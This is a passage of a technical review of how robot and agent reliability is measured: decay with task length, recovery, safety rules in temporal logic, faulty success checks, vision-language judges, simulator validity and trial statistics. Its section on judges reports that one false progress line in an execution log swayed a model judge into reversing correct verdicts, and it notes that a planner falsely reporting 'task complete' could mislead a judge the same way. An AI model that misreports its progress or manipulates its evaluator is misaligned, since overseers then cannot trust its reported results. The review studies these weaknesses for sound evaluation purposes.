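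GDS = Σ wᵢcᵢ

The **variance amplification factor** (VAF) compares how much success varies between tasks at different lengths:

VAF = variance of success on long tasks / variance of success on short tasks

Khanal and colleagues calculated it with the two longer bands on top and the two shorter bands below.

The **meltdown onset point** (MOP) is the first step at which an agent's choice of tools becomes disorderly. The software looks at the last five tool calls, takes the share pᵢ that went to each tool and computes the entropy

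H(t) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The onset point is the first step t where H(t) > θ and H(t) − H(t − 5) > δ. The study used θ = 1.711 bits and δ = 0. These are the results for six of the ten models, without the notepad:

| Model | Success, shortest tasks (%) | Success, longest tasks (%) | GDS, longest tasks | VAF | Longest-task runs with a meltdown alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 95 | 83 | 0.89 | 2.60 | 13 |
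| DeepSeek V3 | 93 | 82 | 0.87 | 2.49 | 19 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 91 | 69 | 0.73 | 2.37 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73 | 50 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 77 | 31 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 | 6 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0 |

Across all ten models, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 53% on the longest. Results on short tasks did not predict some of the differences between models on long ones. For example, Qwen3 30B was slightly ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks but 19 points behind on the longest. The notepad did not improve any model's GDS on long tasks and worsened it for six, perhaps because writing and rereading notes used up steps.

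The variance amplification factor adds little to the success rates. When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and it is largest at 50%. Qwen3 32B succeeded in 72.7% of attempts in the shorter bands and 48.8% in the longer ones. Dividing the variance for the longer bands by that for the shorter ones gives (0.488 × 0.512) / (0.727 × 0.273) = 1.26, which is the published factor. The same calculation comes within 0.35 of the published value for every other model. Khanal and colleagues call a high factor a sign of capability and advise choosing models that combine it with high success on long tasks. But a model that succeeded in 94% of attempts at every length would be a better choice, even though its factor would be about 1.

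A more serious problem with the meltdown alarm is that its entropy threshold of 1.711 bits amounts to "four or more different tools in five calls". Entropy over five calls is at most 1.52 bits with three different tools and at least 1.92 with four. An agent that repeats one failing call has zero entropy and never sets off the alarm, although Khanal and colleagues count such loops as meltdown. They attribute the two best models' high alarm rates to ambitious strategies that went wrong, but more varied tool use would produce the same pattern even in runs where nothing went wrong.

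### Which scores suit a robot

The decay curve is the easiest measure to transfer to robots, provided the tester measures task length in subgoals, as LADDER does, and repeats each task. Human working time is a poor measure of length even for digital tasks. Some documents that take people 45 to 60 minutes to process needed only four to eight tool calls, and the average GDS for document processing barely fell as tasks got longer (0.74 to 0.71), while in software engineering it fell from 0.90 to 0.44.

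Partial credit also works for robots, but it can reward a run that ends dangerously. Suppose the kitchen task gives 0.3 for heating the soup, 0.2 for putting the bowl on the table, 0.2 for turning off the stove and 0.3 for serving. The run scores 1 despite the broken rule. If the robot had stopped for good after step 6, it would have scored 0.5 even though it left the stove on and unattended.

The meltdown score works poorly for robots. A VLA makes no tool calls, and a stuck robot often repeats itself, which lowers the entropy. If each kind of action in the kitchen run counts as a tool, the first five steps and the last five both have an entropy of 1.92 bits. That is above the threshold, but the score also requires entropy to rise, so it doesn't flag a meltdown. A long period without progress would be a better warning sign for a robot.

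Scoring each step makes drift easier to see. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this for digital agents on long decision-making tasks. The share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. The first error typically came about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it.

### Slips and recoveries

Robots directed by the strongest current models recover more often than that. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-6 Astra controlling robots directly on 12 manipulation benchmarks. Astra had to state the purpose of every command it sent. A separate Astra instance then used camera images from before and after the command to judge whether it had achieved that purpose or failed.

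Almost half of the successful episodes (49.8%) contained at least one failed action. Astra recovered from 38.9% of failed actions within ten further actions, and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. Episodes with one or two failed actions succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for episodes with none. A quarter of the episodes with no failed actions still failed, so scoring individual actions doesn't account for every failure.

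One reason may be that the critic compares each action with the robot's own stated purpose. Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, which Du and colleagues take as evidence that Astra reliably connects words to objects. But a robot that misread the instruction, announced the wrong object and picked it up would pass this test. In the kitchen run, the critic would mark step 2 as failed and step 3 as the recovery. It would mark step 6 as achieved, because the robot's stated purpose was to carry the bowl to the table and it did.

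VLAs recover much less well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, let six models attempt LIBERO tasks, saved the simulator state after failures that had occurred naturally and started new episodes from there. The benchmark has 2,178 such states at four levels of difficulty. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97.9% of LIBERO-Goal episodes from the normal starting positions, but far fewer from these states:

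| Level | What the robot has to do | OpenVLA-OFT, success on LIBERO-Goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action, because the scene has hardly changed | 56.9 |
| 2 | Adapt the action to an object that has moved but is still usable | 30.8 |
| 3 | Restore the object first, such as a bowl that a failed grasp displaced | 8.9 |
| 4 | Clear away something else that now blocks the task | 3.9 |

The benchmark excludes slips that the robot would overcome just by carrying on, so its rates are not comparable with Astra's 57.7%. Training on 3,184 human demonstrations of recovery raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall rate on LIBERO-Goal only from 24.6% to 27.0%. Recovery was also worse when models carried out longer sequences of movements between observations.

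Liu and colleagues also define recovery consistency as 1 minus the standard deviation of recovery rates across tasks. As with outcome consistency, a robot that always failed would score a perfect 1. Cosmos-Predict2-Policy scored highest, at 0.88, though it never recovered from a level 4 failure and did poorly on most others.

Recovery rates measured on physical robots are based on few events. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a study of a low-cost arm, reports that π0.5 recovered from 31% of intermediate failures and SmolVLA from 3%. ACT, a smaller policy, recovered in two of 31 opportunities, or 6%.

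Testers can collect more failures by causing them deliberately, but they then have to confirm that each one happened. *RePO-VLA* (2026) describes software that labels each moment of a run as normal, error or recovery, and starts scoring recovery only after it has verified the fault. A robot can correct an error and still not finish the task, so *Replan for Error Recovery* (2026) reports one rate for correcting the induced error and another for then completing the task without further errors.

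Digital agents recover from injected faults more easily than robots do. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) made software tools time out, refuse requests or return incomplete data. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, using an average of 1.2 extra tool calls. A timeout usually leaves the task unchanged, so the agent can try again, but a robot's failed grasp may have knocked a bowl off the counter.

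### Resilience scores for household robots

Two robots may recover equally often while one wastes far more effort. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures this wasted effort and two other properties for ten systems on 400 simulated household tasks. The researchers disturbed the physical scene, the instruction or the state of objects, at strengths λ from 0 to 1. The paper gives only the types of disturbance and leaves the details to its website, so it doesn't explain what a strength of 0.5 involves.

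Recovery cost adds up the extra work from step a, where the run leaves its normal course, to step b, where it returns:

recovery cost = (1/W) Σ (time for step t / normal time for step t) × gₜ, summed from a to b

W is the normal amount of work left at step a. The term gₜ measures how far planning effort, physical effort and accumulated problems exceed their usual levels. For the slip in the kitchen run, the sum would cover steps 2 and 3. Step 6 would add to the cost only if the software could already recognise an unattended stove as a risk.

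Instability, β, is the largest change in how erratically the system behaves, relative to the size of the disturbance. Stress capacity, λ*, is the strongest disturbance at which the system still operates acceptably. The software judges acceptability by comparing progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with fixed thresholds and averaging the worst results.

| System | Success (%) | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
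|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3 | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8 | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5 | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8 | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5 | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| CycleVLA | 22.2 | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 |

Disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was nearly five times as high. Improving one property often made another worse. For example, a change that helped one system keep working under heavier disturbances also raised its recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

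The scores are hard to interpret without the success rate. ReAct completed only 38.5% of tasks, and its recovery cost may have been the lowest because it seldom recovered from difficult faults. CycleVLA completed 22.2% and still had a stress capacity of 0.72, so the thresholds for "acceptable" operation must be lenient.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) specifies its disturbances more clearly, but its tests take place in a text-based grid game. The conditions change every 25 steps, the game moves the player every 50, and the player's abilities change every 100. On the largest grid, Gemini 3 Pro won 38% of 50 games and GPT-5 mini won 30%, a difference of four games. But GPT-5 mini needed 42 steps per win, compared with 73 for Gemini 3 Pro, and lost far fewer points to hazards and other penalties.

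### Safety rules in temporal logic

To detect the error at step 6 reliably, the software needs the rule itself. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, write safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time. The operator G means "always" and F means "eventually". In this notation, "never leave the stove on unattended" becomes

G(StoveOn → RobotAtStove)

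This means that in every state where the stove is on, the robot is beside it. Many of SENTINEL's rules for dangerous appliances are weaker and follow the pattern

G(StoveOn → F StoveOff)

which requires only that the robot turns the stove off at some point. The kitchen run satisfies the weaker rule, because the stove goes off at step 8, but breaks the stronger one at step 6. A tester who wrote only the weaker formula would pass the run. A limit such as "within ten minutes" needs an extended logic, which Zhan and colleagues left out because their simulators don't model time accurately enough.

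They check safety at three stages. In the first, a language model translates each rule from English into a formula, and software tests whether it is logically equivalent to one that experts prepared. GPT-5.5 translated 71.4% of the rules correctly. Models translated flat bans more accurately than conditional rules such as the one about the stove.

In the second stage, software checks the model's plan against the experts' formulas before the robot moves. It would catch the error at step 6 if the plan listed the trip to the dining room between turning the stove on and turning it off. On 91 long household tasks, 89.9% of GPT-5.5's plans were safe.

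The third stage checks what happens when the robot carries out its actions in AI2-THOR, a household simulator. Each model attempts each task five times. The software merges runs that begin alike into a tree and checks every branch. This takes 0.8 seconds for 100 runs, compared with 18 seconds when they are checked one by one. GPT-5.5 was safe in 67.3% of its runs. The second and third stages used different simulators and tasks, so the gap between 89.9% in the second and 67.3% in the third is only suggestive. Some hazards do appear only in the robot's movements, however. In 20 tasks, the robot had to move a lit candle without bringing it within half a metre of anything flammable. A plan to pick up the candle and put it on a shelf looks harmless, but the route may pass a towel. GPT-5 completed none of its 100 attempts at these tasks safely.

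Zhan and colleagues compared 120 short tasks with 91 long ones. Some models received a text description of the scene and wrote all their actions in advance. Others also received an image after every step and chose one action at a time.

| Model | Success, short (%) | Success, long (%) | Safe, short (%) | Safe, long (%) | Both, short (%) | Both, long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, text | 70.0 | 45.3 | 86.4 | 10.3 | 51.4 | 3.7 |
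| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 57.5 | 52.5 | 43.1 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, text | 58.3 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 15.4 | 23.9 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5, images | 59.7 | 48.4 | 87.8 | 41.4 | 51.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, images | 58.5 | 42.5 | 64.8 | 42.5 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, images | 50.0 | 4.8 | 69.7 | 87.6 | 26.3 | 1.8 |

Safety fell much more than success for the text-only models. Almost three quarters of GPT-5's successes on short tasks were safe, but only about one in twelve of its successes on long tasks were. Part of this drop is expected, since a longer run gives the robot more chances to break a rule. The long tasks also came from a different source, the ALFRED benchmark, so they may contain more hazards. These are 2025 models, and Zhan and colleagues do not give separate results for short and long tasks for GPT-5.5.

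The results suggest that images help models notice hazards. But the models with images could also react after each step, and this alone might explain much of their advantage. Gemma was the safest model on long tasks, but it completed almost none of them.

SENTINEL can find violations but can't prove that a robot is safe, because it checks only the runs testers sampled against the rules people wrote. Zhan and colleagues tried it with a physical arm on one task, heating food in a microwave that already contained a metal can. When the arm carried out the plan that SENTINEL had marked as unsafe, it did leave the can inside the microwave.

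### Successes that break a rule

The agents in SENTINEL chose from a short list of named actions, but VLAs that output continuous movements also break rules in successful runs. According to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), the benchmark *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18 to 28% of episodes. In RoboCasa, 38 to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

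These violations vary in seriousness. *SafeVLA-Bench* tracks the margin by which a run satisfies or breaks each rule at every moment. In one successful run, the contact force exceeded its limit for a single control step. In another, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to the task and left it there. The two would look the same in a simple count, so a tester should also record how large each violation was and how long it lasted.

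A fair comparison must also account for how often each robot encounters a hazard. *SafeManip* (2026) divides the number of violations by the number of times a rule applied. The kitchen robot turned on the stove once and left it unattended, so it broke the rule on its only opportunity, although nine of its ten steps were safe. On complex tasks in *SafeManip*, the policies with the highest success rates also had the most violations per opportunity. That comparison covered only five policies and was not statistically significant, but it does not support the assumption that more capable robots are safer.

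*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) separately counts safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, which is the clearest way to report such results. The kitchen run was an unsafe success. Gemma's long runs were mostly safe failures, and a robot that gave up at step 6 would have produced an unsafe failure.

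## Errors from judges, simulators and too few trials

Every score described so far depends on judging whether the robot succeeded, failed or broke a rule in each episode. If those judgments are often wrong, the score is wrong too, even with many episodes. A simulator can also behave differently from a real kitchen, and thousands of episodes provide less evidence than one might expect when they cover only a handful of tasks.

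### Faulty goal checks

In simulation, a few lines of code usually determine whether a trial counts as a success. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited these checks for 142 tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model read each instruction and its check and looked for situations in which the check might not match the instruction. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original check. A second model, which never saw the code, judged the resulting scenes from pictures.

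The audit found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. Forty defects let an incomplete task pass, and 21 marked a completed task as failed. One check accepted a computer mouse as "on the stand" while the gripper still held it 21 cm above the stand, because the code checked the command to open the gripper but not the fingers. Another rejected a stapler on its mat because it was 5° away from an angle that the instruction didn't mention.

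Song and colleagues repaired the checks and scored the same episodes again. These are five of the policies they tested:

| Benchmark | Policy | Original check (%) | Repaired check (%) | Verdicts changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | X-VLA | 64.9 | 61.6 | 4.7 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | π0.5 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| RoboCasa365 | GR00T N1.5, 30% of training data | 37.7 | 33.8 | 5.4 |
| RoboDojo | Rex-M1 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 4.5 |
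| RoboDojo | VPP | 30.0 | 39.1 | 9.1 |

The policies ranked in the same order on all three benchmarks, but Rex-M1's lead over VPP shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. Results on individual tasks changed far more. X-VLA's success rate at clicking a bell fell from 95% to 20%, because its gripper often stopped above the bell without touching it.

Song and colleagues did not test paraphrases, but overly strict and overly lenient checks could both distort the measured drop in success when instructions are paraphrased. After a rewording, a strict check could fail the robot for putting the stapler down at a slightly different, harmless angle, while a lenient one could pass it even though the gripper stopped short of the bell. Overly strict checks may be common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes an analysis of 413 episodes that one strong agent failed. In 79 of them, the agent failed on a criterion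 that the instruction did not state, and in 19 on one that contradicted the instruction.

### People and vision-language models as judges

A physical robot has no stored list of exact object positions, so a person or a model has to judge each attempt. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to judge robot behaviour, describes a person's verdict as the closest to what the task means, but also the most expensive. People also make mistakes, and studies seldom report how many. In a paraphrase test, a rater who knows which wording the robot received may expect unusual wordings to fail.

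Vision-language models are cheaper judges, and researchers increasingly use them. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but little better than guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. None exceeded 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly.

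This pattern helps paraphrase tests a little, because judges detect a wrong object more easily than a loose grasp, and Kim and colleagues found that most failures under paraphrase involve the arm leaving its usual path. But judges also report events that didn't happen. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), Gemini 3.1 reported an attempted grasp in more than half of the episodes in which the gripper touched nothing.

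A judge's record on one collection of videos may not carry over to another. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two judges that came first and fourth of 22 on their own set of 2,831 real-robot episodes, but the larger one scored only 0.62 in FailBench. Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. Navasardyan and colleagues found that models tend to assume success when the evidence is unclear. In *OSCAR* (2026), GPT-5 erred the other way on 100 real clips, recognising 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes.

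### RoboRMBench: one video, different verdicts

A vision-language judge reads the instruction as well as watching the video, so its scores can also change when the instruction is rephrased. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to measure this. It contains 2,390 recordings of real robots, each with a correct label for how much of the task the robot had completed, and 21,673 verified paraphrases of the instructions, about nine per recording. Some paraphrases change individual words, some change the sentence structure and some restate the action or the goal.

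The judge's progress score should stay the same when only the wording of the instruction changes, because the judge sees the same movements. In many cases the score changed, and a paraphrase alone could turn a "failure" into a "success". The problem affected both proprietary and open models and grew as the paraphrases moved further from the original. Using a larger model or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce the problem. Models trained specifically to score robot recordings were much more stable.

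That last result is about stability under paraphrase rather than accuracy, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with FailBench, where specialised failure detectors did worse than nearly all the general models. Two of those detectors answered "failure" almost every time, which would make them stable but inaccurate.

To see how such a judge affects a robot's score, let p be the robot's true success rate, r the share of successes that the judge recognises and s the share of failures that it recognises. The measured success rate is

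q = rp + (1 − s)(1 − p)

The first row below uses GPT-5's figures from *OSCAR*. The other rows are invented to show what a paraphrase could do.

| Case | True success (%) | r | s | Measured success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 80 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 54.8 |
| Paraphrase: robot unchanged, judge misses more successes | 80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrase: robot worse, judge unchanged | 60 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 43.6 |
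| Paraphrase: robot worse, judge accepts more failures | 60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 54.8 |

In the second row, the judge's errors produce a measured drop of almost 13 points for a perfectly stable robot. The result looks much like the third row, where the robot did get worse. In the last row, the judge's errors completely mask a 20-point drop.

The simplest precaution is to give the judge the original instruction, whatever wording the robot received. The judge's errors can still shrink the measured drop, as in the third row, where a true drop of 20 points is measured as 11. Dividing the measured drop by r + s − 1 (here 0.56) gives the true drop if r and s are the same under both wordings. But they may differ even when the judge's prompt is fixed, because the robot may fail in different ways under each wording. The estimates of r and s are also rough. With 50 successful clips, an r of 0.66 could plausibly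 be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.78.

The judge should also see only the video and the instruction. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, added one false log line indicating that the robot was making progress. GPT-6.1 Sol then reversed 32 of 91 correct verdicts, but it reversed none when the added line was neutral. A planner that reports "task complete" too early could mislead a judge in the same way.

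This problem doesn't affect the drops on LIBERO-Para, because its goal checks don't use the instruction. The problem will matter more as paraphrase tests move to physical robots.

### Do simulated results hold on real robots?

Researchers usually validate a simulator by running several policies both in it and on a real robot, then reporting the correlation between the two sets of success rates. These correlations are often high. For example, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies in a learned world model, which predicts video of the results of a robot's actions.

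Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, examined how much performance a team could lose by trusting a high correlation between simulated and real results. He collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation. None was high enough to guarantee that the best-scoring policy in simulation for each task would perform within five percentage points of the best policy in reality. Even with a correlation of 0.995, the loss could reach 14.4 points. One reason is that a simulator can achieve a high correlation by reproducing which tasks are easy and which are hard, even if it ranks the policies incorrectly within each task.

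Another common score, the mean maximum rank violation, is more informative for this purpose. It finds, for each policy, the largest gap in real performance to any policy that the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, and averages these gaps across policies. The world model's value was 0.002. By Viola's formulas, that value limits the loss to about 1 point with six policies, whereas the correlation alone limits it to about 32.

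These limits describe the worst case, and actual losses were usually smaller. Viola had complete results for eight robot evaluators, including simulators, world models and an automatic scorer. Choosing one policy for all tasks by its average score lost less than half a point with seven of them and 8.7 points with the eighth. Choosing a policy separately for each task was riskier. When Viola compared SIMPLER with real trials from AutoEval, an automated robot test station, this method lost 41.5 points, while using the best overall policy for every task would have lost 25.5.

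Current evidence therefore supports using simulators to choose between policies on overall performance, at least among the three to six policies in these comparisons. LADDER's three systems also ranked in the same order on real arms. Simulated success rates are less dependable. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), which matched tasks and training data across simulation and the real robot, VLAs and a coding agent generally did worse on the real robot, although a few scores rose. The paper attributes the decline to more complex physical contact and visual clutter.

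None of this shows whether a simulator predicts the effect of rewording. Morgan and colleagues report strong correlations between their simulated and real results, but their real tests included no paraphrases. To find out, a tester would have to run the same paraphrases in simulation and on the real robot, then check whether the same ones cause failures in both.

Simulators are known to model contact poorly. Song and colleagues cite SimuGuard, a study that traced false contact effects in RoboTwin to one constant in the physics engine. Success on tasks involving containers rose after a repair. Simulated sensor data is also often too clean. Some of LADDER's systems, for example, received exact depth images. Simulated episodes usually begin with a fresh robot, whereas a real one that has worked all day may have a warm motor, a greasy gripper or a knocked camera, and these faults can build up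 across tasks. Resetting the simulator removes them, so even a ten-subgoal episode is weak evidence of how a robot will perform over a month of use.

A small number of real trials can correct a larger simulated test. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which runs some cases in both settings and shifts the simulated result by the average difference:

estimated real success = simulated success on all cases + average (real − simulated) on the paired cases

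Suppose a robot succeeds in 72% of 2,000 simulated episodes. In 100 cases run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 70 times in simulation and 58 times in reality. Subtracting this 12-point difference from 72% gives an estimated real-world success rate of 60%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 paired cases, so running more simulations would hardly help.

Several laboratories could also run the same paraphrases on real robot arms, using copies of one test station. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a low-cost station made from standard parts, and independently built copies gave consistent results.

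### Uncertainty with independent trials

According to Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, tests of physical robots often use only 10 to 60 trials. A 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain the resulting success rate is. If testers repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small tests:

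(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of independent trials and z = 1.96. If a robot succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the interval runs from 48% to 85%, so robots with quite different abilities could easily produce this result.

The amount of real data also limits how well anyone can validate a simulator. Viola examined four real experiments that had published their trial counts. In all four, the uncertainty in the full results was so large that even a perfect simulator could not guarantee a choice within five points of the best.

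### Why 4,092 phrasings can count as 98

The Wilson formula assumes that trials are independent, but episodes in a paraphrase test are not, because many phrasings share a task and repeats share both a phrasing and a scene. If a robot is bad at opening drawers, it will fail with many phrasings of "open the drawer", and the hundredth failure will add little information to the first ten.

The within-task correlation, ρ, measures how alike results from the same task are. It is 0 if the task makes no difference and 1 if all results from a task are identical. With n results in groups of m, the effective sample size is

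effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

LIBERO-Para has 4,092 phrasings over ten tasks, or about 409 per task. If ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 408.2 × 0.1 = 41.8, and 4,092/41.8 = 98. The 4,092 phrasings then carry about as much information as 98 independent trials. The margins below are for a success rate of 60%:

| Within-task correlation | Effective sample size | Approximate margin of error (points) |
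|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,092 | ±1.5 |
| 0.01 | 805 | ±3.4 |
| 0.1 | 98 | ±9.7 |
| 0.3 | 33 | ±16.7 |

The value of 0.1 for ρ is illustrative. A tester can estimate the real value from the results, though only roughly with ten tasks. Writing more phrasings would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ, which is 10/0.1 = 100 here.

Adding repeats helps even less. With T tasks, P phrasings per task and R repeats of each, the variance of the average success rate is

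V = (task variance)/T + (phrasing variance)/(TP) + (repeat variance)/(TPR)

Suppose these three variances are 0.024, 0.120 and 0.096. Running every LIBERO-Para sentence five times takes 20,460 episodes and gives a margin of ±9.7 points. A test with 40 tasks, 20 phrasings per task and no repeats takes 800 episodes and gives ±5.8 points. Some repeats are still necessary to separate the effect of wording from chance, but most of the effort should go into new tasks. Scenes add another term to the formula if each task has its own set of layouts.

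If a factory robot will only ever do the ten tasks in the test, the first term disappears, because the claim doesn't extend to other tasks. A claim about household tasks in general needs the full formula.

### Comparing wordings in pairs

A paraphrase drop can be more precise than the success rates behind it if the tester runs both wordings from the same layouts. Suppose a robot attempts the same 100 layouts with each wording. It succeeds with both in 60, fails with both in 15, succeeds only with the original in 18 and succeeds only with the paraphrase in 7. Its success rate drops 11 points, from 78% with the original to 67% with the paraphrase.

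The exact McNemar test uses only the 25 layouts where the results differ. If wording made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to favor either wording, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur 4.3% of the time. A test that ignored the pairing would give about 8%, so the same data would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

*LIBERO-MAX* (2026) used this method to compare 14 policies before and after changes to the scene, on 8,000 pairs of episodes. It also applied a Holm correction, which sets stricter significance thresholds to account for many comparisons, a problem that also arose in Watts and Cui's search for single-word edits. The paper notes that its intervals don't cover differences between training runs, so they apply to the released models, not to retrained versions.

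McNemar's test still assumes that the pairs are independent. If the pairs come from a few tasks, the tester can instead use the cluster bootstrap, which means resampling whole tasks at random, recalculating the drop each time and taking the range that contains 95% of the results. This method is unreliable with as few as ten tasks.

### Stopping a test early

Testers on physical robots often want to stop as soon as the answer looks clear. With an ordinary test, checking after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces far more than 5% false alarms. Snyder and colleagues' method, N-SCORE, allows continuous checking. It starts with an evidence score of 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

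1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the two policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the software chooses from earlier trials. If policy 1 is no better on average, the score isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore stop at 20 and conclude that policy 1 is better. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only policy 1 succeeds would be enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6.

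On existing data from robot tests, the method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Scoring partial credit usually separated policies faster than scoring only success or failure. For a paraphrase test, r₁ could be the result with the original wording and r₀ the result with the paraphrase. The method assumes independent trials, so the tester should draw tasks and layouts at random instead of finishing one task before starting the next.

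People can also compare two robots without scoring each one. *RoboArena* (2025) reports good rankings of policies after about 100 such comparisons on real robots. But a ranking doesn't show whether the best policy is reliable enough to use.

### When a test finds no failures

A robot that succeeds in all 60 of its trials may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

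f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 60 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is probably below 1% takes 300 failure-free trials, and 0.1% takes 3,000. Targets for dangerous failures of machinery are usually much stricter and apply per hour of operation.

Here too, n must be the effective number of trials. If a robot succeeded with all 4,092 LIBERO-Para phrasings, the rule would appear to limit its failure rate to 0.07%. If the effective number of trials is 98, the limit is about 3%. The tester would have to assume a value for the within-task correlation, because it cannot be estimated when all the results are identical.

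The trials must also resemble real use. Three hundred successes with one pan on one stove are weak evidence that the robot will succeed with other pans, and the limit is meaningless if the judge overlooks failures.

### A minimum report for a wording-and-length test

Several papers propose parts of a reporting standard. Viola recommends that researchers publish the full real and simulated results with the number of trials behind each figure. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of an evaluator who tested each policy twice from ten starting positions without knowing which policy was running, and used an image overlay to put the objects back. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence.

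For a test that varies both wording and task length, a report should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| System | Versions and settings of the robot, low-level policy, planner, any instruction rewriter and the simulator |
| Tasks | How the tester chose them, the number of subgoals, the constraints and the time limit per subgoal |
| Wordings | Every sentence, who or what wrote it and how people checked its meaning, with hints and questions listed separately |
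| Control | Results for a different instruction in the same scene, to show that the robot listens |
| Design | The number of tasks, wordings, layouts and repeats, the order of the trials and the rule for stopping |
| Judge | The goal-check code or the judge's prompt, and its error rates on a human-labelled sample, separately for original and reworded instructions |
| Results | One row per episode with the task, wording, layout, repeat, subgoals completed, verdict and rule violations |
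| Scores | Success for each wording type at each length, paired differences and the worst phrasing as measured in fresh episodes |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that treat whole tasks as the unit, and the number of comparisons the tester made |
| Real robot | The same wordings and lengths on hardware for at least some tasks, or a statement that the results come only from simulation |

The episode-by-episode results are the most valuable item because others can use them to calculate any score in this table and to correct for faults found later. The report applies only to the versions it lists. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, model or tool and retesting whatever it affects.

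## Using stability measurements in approval for safety-critical use

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a robot that cooks at a restaurant stove while staff work beside it. To get it approved, the manufacturer has to show how the robot could hurt someone and how often that is likely to happen. A paraphrase drop or a subgoal count doesn't measure this risk, because many failures in those tests are harmless and some successes are dangerous. The results can still support a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

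### What European law requires

In the European Union, the main law for such a robot is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. The regulation may therefore not cover a robot arm sold for home kitchens, though it would cover the same arm in a restaurant.

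The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For each hazard, the manufacturer estimates how severe an injury could be and how probable it is. It must then remove the hazard if possible, add protection if not, and warn users about any remaining risk. People will predictably call a stove a "hob" or a "range", so a manufacturer could hardly leave rephrased instructions out of this assessment.

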